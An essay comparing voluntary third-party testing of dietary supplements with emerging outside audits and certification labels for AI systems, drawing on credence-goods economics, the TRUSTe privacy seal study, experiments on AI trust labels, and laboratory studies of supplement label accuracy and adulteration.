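# Voluntary Third-Party Testing as a Trust Signal: What Dietary Supplements Show about AI Certification

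## Voluntary testing, and why buyers rely on it

In voluntary third-party testing, a seller pays an outside body to examine its product, though the law doesn't require this, and then tells buyers about the result. US dietary supplement makers use it to set their products apart from competitors'. AI developers have begun to use outside testing in a similar way, and the record in supplements gives some idea of what AI buyers can expect.

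A shopper looking at magnesium capsules labeled 200 milligrams per serving cannot tell whether they contain only half that amount or are contaminated with lead. Taking them for a month would probably not reveal the problem either, because most people would feel no clear difference. A company that wants an AI agent (a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself) to handle its refunds is in much the same position. Even after a successful demonstration, the company cannot tell what the agent will do with an unusual account or a message that a fraudster has written to mislead it, and a first year without reported problems may mean only that nobody has noticed the mistakes.

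### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an older classification of goods by how buyers learn their quality. The older categories were search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it.

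Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists have used "credence good" for two different situations. In car repair, the mechanic decides what the car needs and then sells the repair, and the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. With organic food, shoppers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it.

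Supplements are mostly like organic food, in that shoppers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Testing suits them well because a trustworthy report that the bottle holds 200 milligrams of magnesium supplies the missing fact. The report doesn't show whether the shopper needed magnesium. Alschuler (2026), in *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology*, similarly cautions cancer clinicians that certification can point patients to better-made products but does not guarantee that they work.

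Buying an AI agent is more like taking a car to a garage, and Dulleck and colleagues list software among their prime examples. The company buying the agent often does not know how reliable it has to be for the job, and the seller is advising the company. The company can see from a test score how well the agent handled refunds, but judging whether that is good enough for its own customers is a separate and harder problem.

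Markets in which the seller also diagnoses the problem, as at a garage, have a poor record. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a field experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Competition does not necessarily prevent this. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, proved that some fraud always remains in their model of two competing suppliers. They attribute it to the buyer's ignorance combined with one firm both making the diagnosis and selling the service. Handing the judgement to a third party, which is neither the seller nor the buyer, separates the diagnosis from the sale.

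Dulleck and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment that bears on how much an outside check can do. Their 936 participants traded in a market where the seller learned whether the buyer needed a cheap or a costly service, chose which to provide, and chose which to charge for. The researchers switched four conditions on and off:

- liability, under which the seller had to provide a service that met the need;
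- verifiability, under which the buyer could see which service the seller had provided, and so could not pay for a different one;
- reputation, under which buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds;
- competition, under which buyers could choose among several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability had a large effect and verifiability had hardly any. A certificate is closer to verifiability, because it shows what the seller delivered but doesn't by itself oblige the seller to fix a problem. The finding probably has little bearing on capsules, whose buyers already know what they want, but it is a more relevant warning for the company with the refund agent.

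Outsiders can also check some qualities more easily than others. The 2021 paper *AI Certification* distinguishes credence attributes, which outside parties can detect only as a trend over repeated observations, from "Potemkin" attributes, which they cannot detect at all without inside information. Anyone can buy a bottle of supplements and send it to a laboratory, but testing the bottle won't show whether the factory cleaned its mixer between products last week. Similarly, outsiders can observe a public AI model's answers over many trials, but they cannot see its training data unless the developer opens its records.

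If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they have no reason to pay more for the good ones, and sellers lose money by spending more on quality. Holland, writing about organic food, draws the standard conclusion that such markets need third-party certification, liability or rules that make quality verifiable. Supplement buyers seem to want certification. INFORMED's *New Consumer Survey* (2026) covered about 2,000 recent buyers in Britain and the United States, and presents independent testing as a main influence on their choices. However, INFORMED sells certification, so it had an interest in that result, and what people say in a survey can differ from what they buy.

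### What the law checks before a supplement goes on sale

Buyers want voluntary testing partly because the government checks so little before a supplement goes on sale. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treats supplements as a category of food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may be sold, but it has no authority to approve supplements beforehand, according to its *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, and companies generally don't have to show it their evidence of safety. Cara Welch, speaking in an FDA podcast as director of the agency's supplement office, said that companies can lawfully bring most products to market without FDA knowing. She said there were more than 100,000 products on the market, and that the agency had supported a law that would require companies to list theirs.

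The main exception concerns new dietary ingredients, which are those not marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994. Unless such an ingredient is already in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form, a seller must notify FDA at least 75 days before marketing a product that contains it and explain why it expects the product to be safe. FDA issued final guidance on these notices in October 2026 (Daniells 2026, *NDI notifications*). FDA reviews the notices, but the law does not give it the power to approve products here either.

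The law does impose manufacturing rules, known as current good manufacturing practice, to ensure that a product has the right identity, purity, strength and composition. These rules have bound every US manufacturer since June 2010. FDA inspects factories for compliance, and firms must forward reports of serious harm to the agency. In *Common questions and misconceptions about dietary supplements and the industry*, Antonio, Antonio and colleagues (2025) therefore dispute the idea that nobody regulates supplements. They argue that FDA has ample authority and that the gaps come from too little enforcement. Some of them work for or advise supplement companies, but they are right about the law as written.

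Manufacturing rules do not assure shoppers of what is in a particular bottle unless someone checks. FDA does not test supplements before sale. It uses its limited laboratory capacity first for emergencies and injuries, then for products it suspects of fraud or contamination, and only then for routine samples. The agency suggests that people who want to know what is in a particular product ask the manufacturer or a commercial laboratory.

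Labels also carry a disclaimer that is easy to misread. A seller may make a "structure/function claim", such as "calcium builds strong bones", without FDA's approval if it has evidence for the claim, but it may not claim that the product treats or prevents a disease. The label must carry the words "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration", either next to the permitted claim or linked to it by a symbol, followed by a sentence saying that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Under FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the agency no longer insists that the disclaimer appear on every panel of the label that bears a claim, but the disclaimer is still required. It concerns the advertised benefit, not the contents, so neither its presence nor its absence shows whether the bottle holds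 what the label lists.

### Tests, certificates, audits and accreditation

Words like "tested" and "certified" can refer to several different activities. A test measures something in a sample. For example, a laboratory might find 198 milligrams of magnesium in capsules from one lot, or production batch. Its written report is confusingly called a certificate of analysis, though it certifies nothing about the next lot. The closest equivalent in AI is running one version of a model through a fixed set of tasks.

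A certificate, strictly speaking, is a certifier's statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. NSF, for example, uses NSF/ANSI 173, an American National Standard for supplements. According to NSF's *Dietary Supplements Claims, Labels and Regulations*, the standard covers label accuracy and contaminants such as heavy metals and pesticides. A company can also obtain a certificate that it manages its AI work according to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. This management-system certificate covers the company's procedures and does not certify any model.

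*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. NSF's programme includes factory audits twice a year. These audits matter because, as Alschuler notes, NSF does not necessarily test every lot, so confidence in the untested lots has to come from how the factory is run. For the most capable AI systems, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the model's internals, and to interview staff.

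Accreditation bodies approve the laboratories and certifiers that do the checking. Entrepreneur describes a supplement badge from the company SuppCo that relies on laboratories accredited under ISO 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory can measure magnesium properly, but it doesn't show who chose the bottle to be tested. Brundage and colleagues propose a multi-tier accreditation programme for AI auditors and a separate "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval.

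Any of these checks can be done by someone with or without a stake in the sale, and the terms first, second and third party mark that difference.

| Who checks | Supplements | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First party (the seller) | A manufacturer tests its own finished lot | A developer evaluates its own model before release |
| Second party (the buyer) | A retailer sends a supplier's capsules to a laboratory | A bank tries to trick an agent into errors before signing the contract |
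| Third party (neither) | NSF audits the factory and examines the product | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests a model before release |

The seller can still influence a third-party tester, which may depend on the seller for its fee and, especially in AI, for access to the product it is testing.

### How outside testing of AI began

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The tester chooses tasks, sets the conditions (which instructions the model receives, which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets), runs the model and scores the results. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find a security flaw in software. Others look for tendencies, such as whether a model will deceive a user when deception would help it finish a task. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to include measurements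 of the organisation that runs the model, and reserve "verification" for checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training.

Most outside testing of AI models began as a voluntary practice. Much of it needs no permission, because researchers can work with public products and published information. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give outsiders more access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even so, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them.

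### Where the comparison holds, and where it may fail

The supplement and AI markets share the features that make voluntary testing attractive. Buyers cannot see the quality they are paying for. Sellers decide whether to have their products tested, and have a large say in who does the testing and which products they examine. Sellers also have to prove little before a product goes on sale. Brundage and colleagues write that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Supplements are legally food, but in the proof required before sale they are more like AI than like the well-inspected industries on that list.

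A supplement is a physical product, which makes the comparison with AI less exact. If a manufacturer has mixed a lot evenly, a few capsules represent the whole lot, and their contents change only slowly after the test. A developer can change a model or the software around it after the test, and customers find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A laboratory can also check a capsule against the 200 milligrams on its label, but a claim that an agent is "safe" has no agreed unit, so someone has to decide what it means before anyone can test it.

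A bad supplement mostly harms the person who swallows it, who is usually the buyer or someone close to the buyer, so the person best placed to demand a mark is also the one at risk. Harms from AI fall on a wider group. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, and the developer's paying customers may have had no complaint about the product. Customers will press for tests of the failures that would cost them money, but there is no particular reason to expect them to press as hard on behalf of strangers. A developer may also use a powerful model only inside its own company, where there is no customer to ask for a certificate. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover that case too.

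## How much a badge can tell a buyer

When buyers cannot judge quality, good products can be driven off the market, as Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"*. (A lemon is American slang for a bad used car.) Suppose a bottle of magnesium that matches its label is worth $20 to a shopper and costs $12 to make, while one that doesn't is worth $5 and costs $4. If half the bottles on the shelf match their labels, a shopper who cannot tell them apart will pay up to $12.50, and the careful makers barely cover their costs. If only a third match, the shopper will pay at most $10, so the careful makers lose money on every bottle and leave. Once shoppers notice, the price drops to $5, although many of them would have paid $15 for a bottle they could be sure of.

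Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. A badge, meaning any displayed sign of testing or approval, is another, but it helps only if careful makers are more likely to have one than careless makers.

### Why a badge has to cost bad sellers more

Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 economics prize with Akerlof (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001), worked out when people can prove a hidden quality by acquiring something visible, such as a degree. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as less able students find the degree harder to earn. Similarly, a seller's signal is informative only if it is harder or more expensive for bad sellers to send than for good ones.

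Suppose a badge brings in an extra $50,000 a year for any supplement maker that displays one. A careful maker pays the certifier $20,000 and passes. A careless maker would first have to spend another $60,000 on better ingredients and cleaner equipment, so it does better without the badge. (If it spends the money anyway, it has become a careful maker, and its badge is accurate.) But if the certifier only sends out a questionnaire, the careless maker can lie on it and get the badge for the same $20,000. Raising the fee would not solve this, because both makers would still buy the badge at $40,000 and neither would at $60,000.

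### Why silence should count against a seller, and often doesn't

When sellers can prove their quality cheaply, buyers should be able to learn something from a seller's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Imagine five makers whose capsules hold 200, 150, 100, 50 and 0 milligrams of magnesium. If all five stay silent, shoppers assume the average, 100 milligrams, so the makers at 200 and 150 gain by publishing a test. Shoppers then expect only 50 milligrams from the other three, and the maker at 100 publishes too. That lowers the expected amount to 25 milligrams, so the maker at 50 also publishes. Only the maker at 0 stays silent, and shoppers can infer that its capsules contain no magnesium.

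Economists call this process unravelling. Lecture notes from MIT describe it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's lemons result, in which good sellers leave the market because they cannot prove their quality. Here, sellers can prove it, which exposes the bad ones.

In practice, voluntary disclosure often leaves buyers unable to tell which products are worse. Tests cost money, so a small maker with a sound product may decide not to buy one. Sellers can also choose what to prove. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI suppliers can advertise the benchmarks on which they do well and say less about limitations and safety risks. It cites research on voluntary nutrition labels in which makers of healthier food disclosed and makers of less healthy food often did not, while mandatory labels changed what people bought.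 If buyers had already inferred that unlabelled food was unhealthy, the mandatory labels would have told them little.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious when quality is undisclosed, and people are not always suspicious enough. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and tried to spot the lies with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and its quality undisclosed, participants who relied on it did worse than they would have done alone. Their results recovered once the researchers revealed how good the AI was. Participants had expected AI to be capable, so they trusted an adviser with no record.

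A certifier may also prefer to reveal little, even if it can measure quality perfectly. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in 1999 for a certifier without competitors, and the five magnesium makers can illustrate a simple version of his argument. The example ignores production costs and assumes that shoppers value a bottle at ten cents for each milligram of magnesium in one capsule, so the bottles are worth $20, $15, $10, $5 and nothing. It also assumes that shoppers treat any uncertified bottle as worthless. If each maker sells one bottle and the certifier publishes exact contents, the most it can collect is $30, for example by charging $10 and serving the top three makers. If it certifies all five and publishes nothing else, a certified bottle is worth the average, $10. Every maker will pay up to $10 to avoid looking worthless, so the certifier collects $50.

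Shoppers learn nothing from that certificate, since the empty bottle has it too. More generally, Lizzeri found that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. He also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

### Working out the odds

How far a shopper should believe a badge depends on three numbers. The base rate, *q*, is the share of all products, with or without the badge, that are sound. Call the share of sound products that have the badge *a*, and the share of unsound products that have it *b*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

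P(sound | badge) = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

The left side is the probability that a product is sound, given that it has the badge. The figures here are illustrative, and real base rates have to come from laboratory surveys. If *q* = 0.18 and *a* = 0.30, then 1,800 of 10,000 products are sound, and 540 of those have the badge. If the certifier is strict and *b* = 0.03, 246 of the 8,200 unsound products also have it, so 540 of the 786 products with the badge are sound, or about 69%. If the certifier is laxer and *b* = 0.15, 1,230 unsound products have the badge, and the probability falls to about 31%.

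A similar calculation covers products without the badge. It replaces *a* with 1 − *a* and *b* with 1 − *b*.

| Share of sound products with badge (*a*) | Share of unsound products with badge (*b*) | Sound, if badge | Sound, if no badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 69% | 14% |
| 30% | 15% | 31% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| 30% | 45% | 13% | 22% |
| 95% | 3% | 87% | 1% |

*Illustrative figures; the base rate is 18% throughout.*

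In the first row, a badge raises the probability that a product is sound from 18% to 69%, but a missing badge lowers it only to 14%, because most sound products don't have the badge either. A shopper who avoids everything without the badge will pass over 1,260 sound products. A missing badge is strong evidence against a product only when nearly all good sellers have the badge, as in the last row.

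The fourth row shows adverse selection, in which worse sellers are more likely than better ones to seek the badge. In that case, shoppers would do better to choose products without it.

The badge multiplies the odds that a product is sound by the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is ten in the first row and two in the second. Even with a ratio of ten, the final odds depend on the starting odds. In an AI market that Erlei and colleagues built, for example, every good system had a high-accuracy label. So did a third of the bad ones, which scored well on tests but had learned from poor data. With three bad systems in a pool of ten, seven of the eight labelled systems were good. With nine bad systems in the pool and the same labelling rules, only one of the four labelled systems was good.

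### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Website seals offered an unusual chance to measure these shares in a real market. TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of how websites handled personal data, and companies including Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider. He compared the member lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnline, with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically.

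SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. Edelman treated a site that failed such tests as untrustworthy. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| | Untrustworthy sites | Trustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
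|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 515,309 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 3 | 284 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 13,196 | 515,898 | 2.5% |

Among sites with the TRUSTe seal, the odds of being untrustworthy were 50 to 874, or about 0.057. The odds among other sites were about 0.026, so sites with the seal had about 2.2 times the odds. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's traffic and type, and also among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which give an automatic tester more chances to detect problems.

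Edelman attributes this to adverse selection caused by weak checks. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and some of its rules repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. He notes that TRUSTe revoked two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. A dubious site could therefore get the seal about as easily as an honest one, so Spence's condition failed. Edelman adds that Lizzeri's theory predicts such low standards.

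Edelman suggests that users kept trusting the seal, though it was a poor guide, because they learn slowly and judge a seal by the companies that had it first. Sites that join later would then benefit from the early members' good name, which gives them a reason to pay for the seal. The membership lists fit this account, since none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. But Edelman had no test results from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had not changed.

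BBBOnline did better than TRUSTe. It charged up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe up to $7,999, so the fee cannot explain the difference. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record there. But the evidence in its favour is thin. Edelman found three untrustworthy sites among its 287 members, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, and the advantage was not statistically significant in his regressions. Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates in all, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

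TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that succeeded had to make changes first. It also said that user complaints had led it to expel one member, Gratis Internet, before New York's attorney general sued that company for selling users' data. TRUSTe disputed Edelman's examples too, saying that two of the four sites he singled out were no longer members and that it had listed a third because of a database error. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two former members had kept their certification while behaving badly, one for at least eight months and the other for at least thirteen.

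TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The seal concerned whether a site told users what it did with their data and gave them a choice, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. The study therefore doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules in all 50 cases. Edelman answers that users don't know the rules and take a seal as a general sign of good business practice.

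The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, later supported the complaint about weak checks. TRUSTe settled with the agency in 2014 for $200,000. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports that TRUSTe had let more than 1,000 websites display the seal without adequately checking that they met the privacy standards. The case did not concern spam or spyware, so it doesn't confirm Edelman's count of untrustworthy sites.

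### How people read seals and AI labels

Edelman's answer to TRUSTe assumes that people take a narrow seal as a general endorsement. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, provide some evidence that they do. They surveyed 302 Swiss adults about the Digital Trust Label, a real certification whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. None of the criteria measures how often an AI gets the answer right. Each participant rated an AI in an everyday use, such as recommending music, and in a more serious one, such as medical diagnosis. They then learned about the label and rated both again as if the AI had earned it.

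On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the serious uses and from 67 to 73 in the everyday ones. The increase may be justified, because someone who mainly fears a data leak has good reason to trust a system more if an auditor has checked its security. The study's design may also have exaggerated the effect, since the same people gave both ratings in one short survey and could guess what the researchers hoped to see. Interviews with 12 other people revealed a clearer misunderstanding. Eleven took "security" to mean roughly what the label's criteria meant by it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" roughly as the criteria did. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

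People also infer things from a label that no auditor could establish. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, the largest with 846 participants, in which some people saw a "trustworthy AI" label on an invented system. One system, MyJob, screened job applications. The label made people rate the systems as more competent, but also raised agreement with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the largest experiment, average scores for this second kind of trust were 4.7 out of 7 with the label and 3.8 without it, a gap at least as large as the one for competence. In another experiment, a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label, although the list gave no evidence of how well the system met them.

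The word "trustworthy" may be part of the problem. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found that calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change attitudes or acceptance, but did make people more likely to think it cared about their well-being. A certifier could apparently use "reliable" without reducing acceptance. A more direct test of Edelman's assumption would show people a mark for one quality, such as privacy, and ask them to rate a different one, such as accuracy. Neither this study nor those of Scharowski and de Almeida did that.

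De Almeida and colleagues also tested how people react to a missing label. Participants who had just seen a labelled system trusted the competence of a second, unlabelled system slightly less than other participants did (3.9 against 4.2 out of 7). By Bayes' rule, a missing label should lower trust, but only slightly where few good systems have one. However, the researchers told all participants that the second system had not received a label, whereas buyers in a real market have to notice this themselves.

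Other studies have found weaker effects, or none. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A review of earlier work in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a possible "tipping point" at which people already trust a product enough that a label adds nothing. Seals can also backfire. In an online experiment with 757 participants, Lins and colleagues found that an unreliable seal or an issuer with little credibility made people sceptical. Sceptical participants suspected the website's owner of trying to manipulate them and felt less protected.

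More trust helps only if people place it in the better products. Erlei and colleagues could check this because they knew which of their AI systems were bad. They asked 330 participants to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and paid them for correct answers. Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones were right 15% of the time on average.

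Accuracy labels helped participants choose better AI systems but did not make them use AI significantly more often. With three bad systems in the pool, participants who saw labels earned about 36 more coins per block of ten decisions than those who did not, equivalent to a little over one extra correct answer. With six bad systems the gain was about 24 coins, and with nine it was 8, too small to distinguish from chance.

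Participants without labels also misjudged the base rate of bad systems, even after repeated feedback. They overestimated it when there were three bad systems and underestimated it when there were six or nine. A buyer who underestimates the base rate will trust a badge too much, even with a correct idea of how strict the certifier is. In one version with nine bad systems, participants saw each system's data quality as well as its accuracy, so they could identify the good one with certainty, but they still delegated only 58% of their decisions.

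## What laboratory tests find in supplements

How much a badge adds depends partly on how many products are already sound. For supplements, the evidence comes from researchers who buy products and have them analysed in a laboratory. They look for four kinds of failure, which need different tests.

| Failure | Example | What the laboratory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ingredient | The label lists ginger, but the capsule holds none | Look for compounds that occur in ginger |
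| Wrong amount | A gummy labelled 3 milligrams holds 6 | Measure the quantity |
| Undeclared ingredient | A "herbal" slimming pill contains a prescription drug | Screen for compounds that are not on the label |
| Contaminant | Protein powder contains lead | Measure the metal and compare it with a safety limit |

### How a laboratory checks a label

*Label Accuracy and Quality of Select Weight-Loss Dietary Supplements* (Crawford, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for finding missing and undeclared ingredients. The researchers bought 44 weight-loss products in shops on or near 12 US military installations between March 2023 and January 2024, and sent them to a laboratory at the University of Mississippi. For a capsule product, the chemists opened five capsules and ground the contents together. They mixed a weighed portion with methanol, a solvent that draws out many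 plant compounds and drugs, and then removed the solids.

Next, liquid chromatography separates the dissolved compounds. A pump pushes the liquid through a packed tube, and the compounds come out at different times because some cling to the packing more than others. A mass spectrometer then gives them an electric charge and measures their mass so precisely that software can estimate their chemical formulas. The Mississippi chemists looked up these formulas in a forensic database of more than 9,000 compounds and in their own library of 15,000 from medicinal plants. Different compounds can share a formula, so the chemists also broke the molecules apart and checked the fragments. Finally, they compared the list of compounds with the label.

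This method does not work well for minerals or fat-soluble vitamins, so it could not check a bottle of magnesium. Laboratories use a related technique for metals. Crawford and her colleagues also did not measure amounts, so a product with a tenth of the promised green tea extract would pass if the instrument could still detect it.

### Missing and undeclared ingredients

Of the 44 weight-loss products, 36 (82%) had inaccurate labels. The chemists could not find at least one listed ingredient in 27 products (61%), and they found undeclared ingredients in 16 (36%). Seven products had both problems. The undeclared ingredients included the stimulants synephrine and theobromine, as well as ordinary nutrients such as choline and tryptophan, but no prescription drugs.

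The 82% figure counts any error, however small. Seven of the 36 products that failed did so only because one ingredient was missing. All 14 products that listed 14 or more ingredients failed, as did 22 of the 30 with shorter lists. Long labels leave more room for mistakes, but they are not the main explanation for the failures.

A product with an accurate label can still be unsafe. One of the eight accurately labelled products listed DMHA, a stimulant that the US military prohibits, as an ingredient.

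None of the 44 products had a seal from BSCG, Informed Sport, NSF or USP, the four certification programmes that Crawford and colleagues recognised. Two had seals with phrases such as "quality tested", but the researchers could not link these to any third party.

The same group had tested two earlier samples with the same method. *Label Accuracy of Weight Loss Dietary Supplements Marketed Online With Military Discounts* (Crawford, Avula and colleagues, 2024) covers up to five products bought from each of 12 companies, found through a Google search for weight-loss supplements with a military discount. *Analysis of Select Dietary Supplement Products Marketed to Support or Boost* (Crawford, Avula and colleagues, 2022) covers the first 30 supplements with at least four stars in an Amazon search for "immune".

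| Sample | Products | Inaccurate label | Missing a listed ingredient | Undeclared ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss, on or near bases | 44 | 36 (82%) | 27 (61%) | 16 (36%) |
| Weight loss, online | 30 | 25 (83%) | 24 (80%) | 7 (23%) |
| Immune health, Amazon | 30 | 17 (57%) | 13 (43%) | 9 (30%) |

The online weight-loss products had fewer undeclared ingredients than those from the bases, but some of those ingredients were more worrying. Two products contained 1,4-DMAA, another stimulant that the military prohibits, without listing it. In the immune-health sample, most of the missing ingredients were plant extracts, such as garlic and ginger. Three products sold as elderberry contained black rice.

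Of the 13 immune-health products with labels rated accurate, two passed because the method could not check any of the ingredients they listed.

### Wrong amounts

Studies of melatonin, a hormone sold in the US as a sleep aid, do measure how much a product contains. In *Quantity of Melatonin and CBD in Melatonin Gummies Sold in the US*, Cohen, Avula and Wang (2023) tested the 25 brands they could buy of the 30 melatonin gummy brands that had entered a federal label database in 2021. One contained no detectable melatonin. The others contained between 74% and 347% of the labeled amount, and only three of the 25 were within 10% of it.

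The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the industry's main trade association, called the analysis flawed and said it confused adult products with children's (*JAMA Research Letter Raises False Alarm Over Levels of Melatonin in Gummies*, 2023). The second objection is relevant to the researchers' advice to parents, but not to whether a gummy matched its label.

FDA researchers later tested a larger sample of 110 melatonin products marketed for children. According to *A Survey of Melatonin in Dietary Supplement Products Sold* (2024), the products contained between 0% and 667% of the labelled amount. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Melatonin doses can vary from what’s on the label. Here’s how much* (2025) reports that half contained 76% to 126% of the labelled amount, which counted as meeting the label, while 20 products contained less and 35 contained more.

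Only 12% of products passed in Cohen's study, compared with 50% in the FDA researchers' study, partly because the FDA researchers accepted a much wider range. Cohen's range is closer to the usual one for medicines. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, gives 90% to 110% as a general guideline for tablets and other solid doses in its *Imported melatonin samples summary report* (2025).

Some of the excess is deliberate. Melatonin can break down in storage, and FDA allows makers to add extra so that the product still contains the labelled amount at the end of its shelf life. The maker of Zarbee's gave this explanation after FDA researchers found 6.24 milligrams in gummies labelled as containing 3. It seems unlikely to explain why a children's chew from Creekside Natural Therapeutics, labelled as containing 0.5 milligrams, contained 3.33. Creekside withdrew the chews and stopped using the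 contract manufacturer that had made them.

### Hidden drugs and banned substances

The most dangerous undeclared ingredients are drugs that give a "natural" product a noticeable effect. In *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018) analysed FDA warnings from 2007 to 2016 and counted 776 products adulterated with drugs. The labels of 98% of these products did not mention the drug.

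Of the 776 products, 353 were for sexual enhancement, and most of these contained sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, or a close chemical relative. Sildenafil can lower blood pressure dangerously in people who take nitrates, and some of them may choose a herbal product because they cannot take Viagra. Another 317 were weight-loss products, 85% of which contained sibutramine, an appetite suppressant that left the US market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart. FDA caught 28 products more than once, and 19 of these contained a different drug the next time.

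FDA has been testing weight-loss products for yellow oleander, a plant that can be fatal if eaten, after investigators found it in products sold as tejocote root. Its warning list was still growing in September 2026, when it reached 33 products (Food Safety News, *FDA issues public warning about more products containing toxic yellow oleander*, 2026). Two of them also contained hidden drugs.

These figures don't show how common adulteration is, because the FDA does not publish how many products it tested to find the 776. The yearly totals also depend on where the agency looks. Of the 92 adulterated muscle-building products, 89 appeared in 2009 and 2010, and a single recall in 2009 covered 66 of them.

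Studies of sports supplements report how many products they tested, but their results vary widely. *Systematic review of undeclared prohibited substances and pharmacological adulterants in dietary supplements* (Al-Saad, Aljaal et al., 2026) covers studies published since 2010 and puts contamination with prohibited or unapproved substances at about 9% to 15% of the products tested. *Dietary Supplements* (Mallick, Camacho et al., 2023) cites an analysis in which 875 of 3,132 products (28%) contained undeclared substances, and another review with rates from 12% to 58%.

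The way researchers choose products explains much of this spread. *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements and recommendations for safe supplement practices* (Jagim, Harty and colleagues, 2023) lists how each US study it reviewed selected its sample. One team tested 13 products that it suspected of containing the stimulant DMAA, and found it in all 13. Another tested 24 products whose labels named higenamine or a synonym, and found it in all 24. A third tested 27 products that had been subject to FDA recalls, and found that two-thirds still contained banned drugs. The last result is useful evidence about recalls, but none of these percentages is a good estimate of how often supplements in ordinary shops are adulterated.

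The broadest sample that Jagim and colleagues describe is also one of the oldest, from 2001 and 2002. Researchers tested 634 supplements from 215 suppliers in 13 countries. None was supposed to contain hormones, but 94 (14.8%) contained steroids or related compounds, at concentrations from 0.01 to 190 micrograms per gram.

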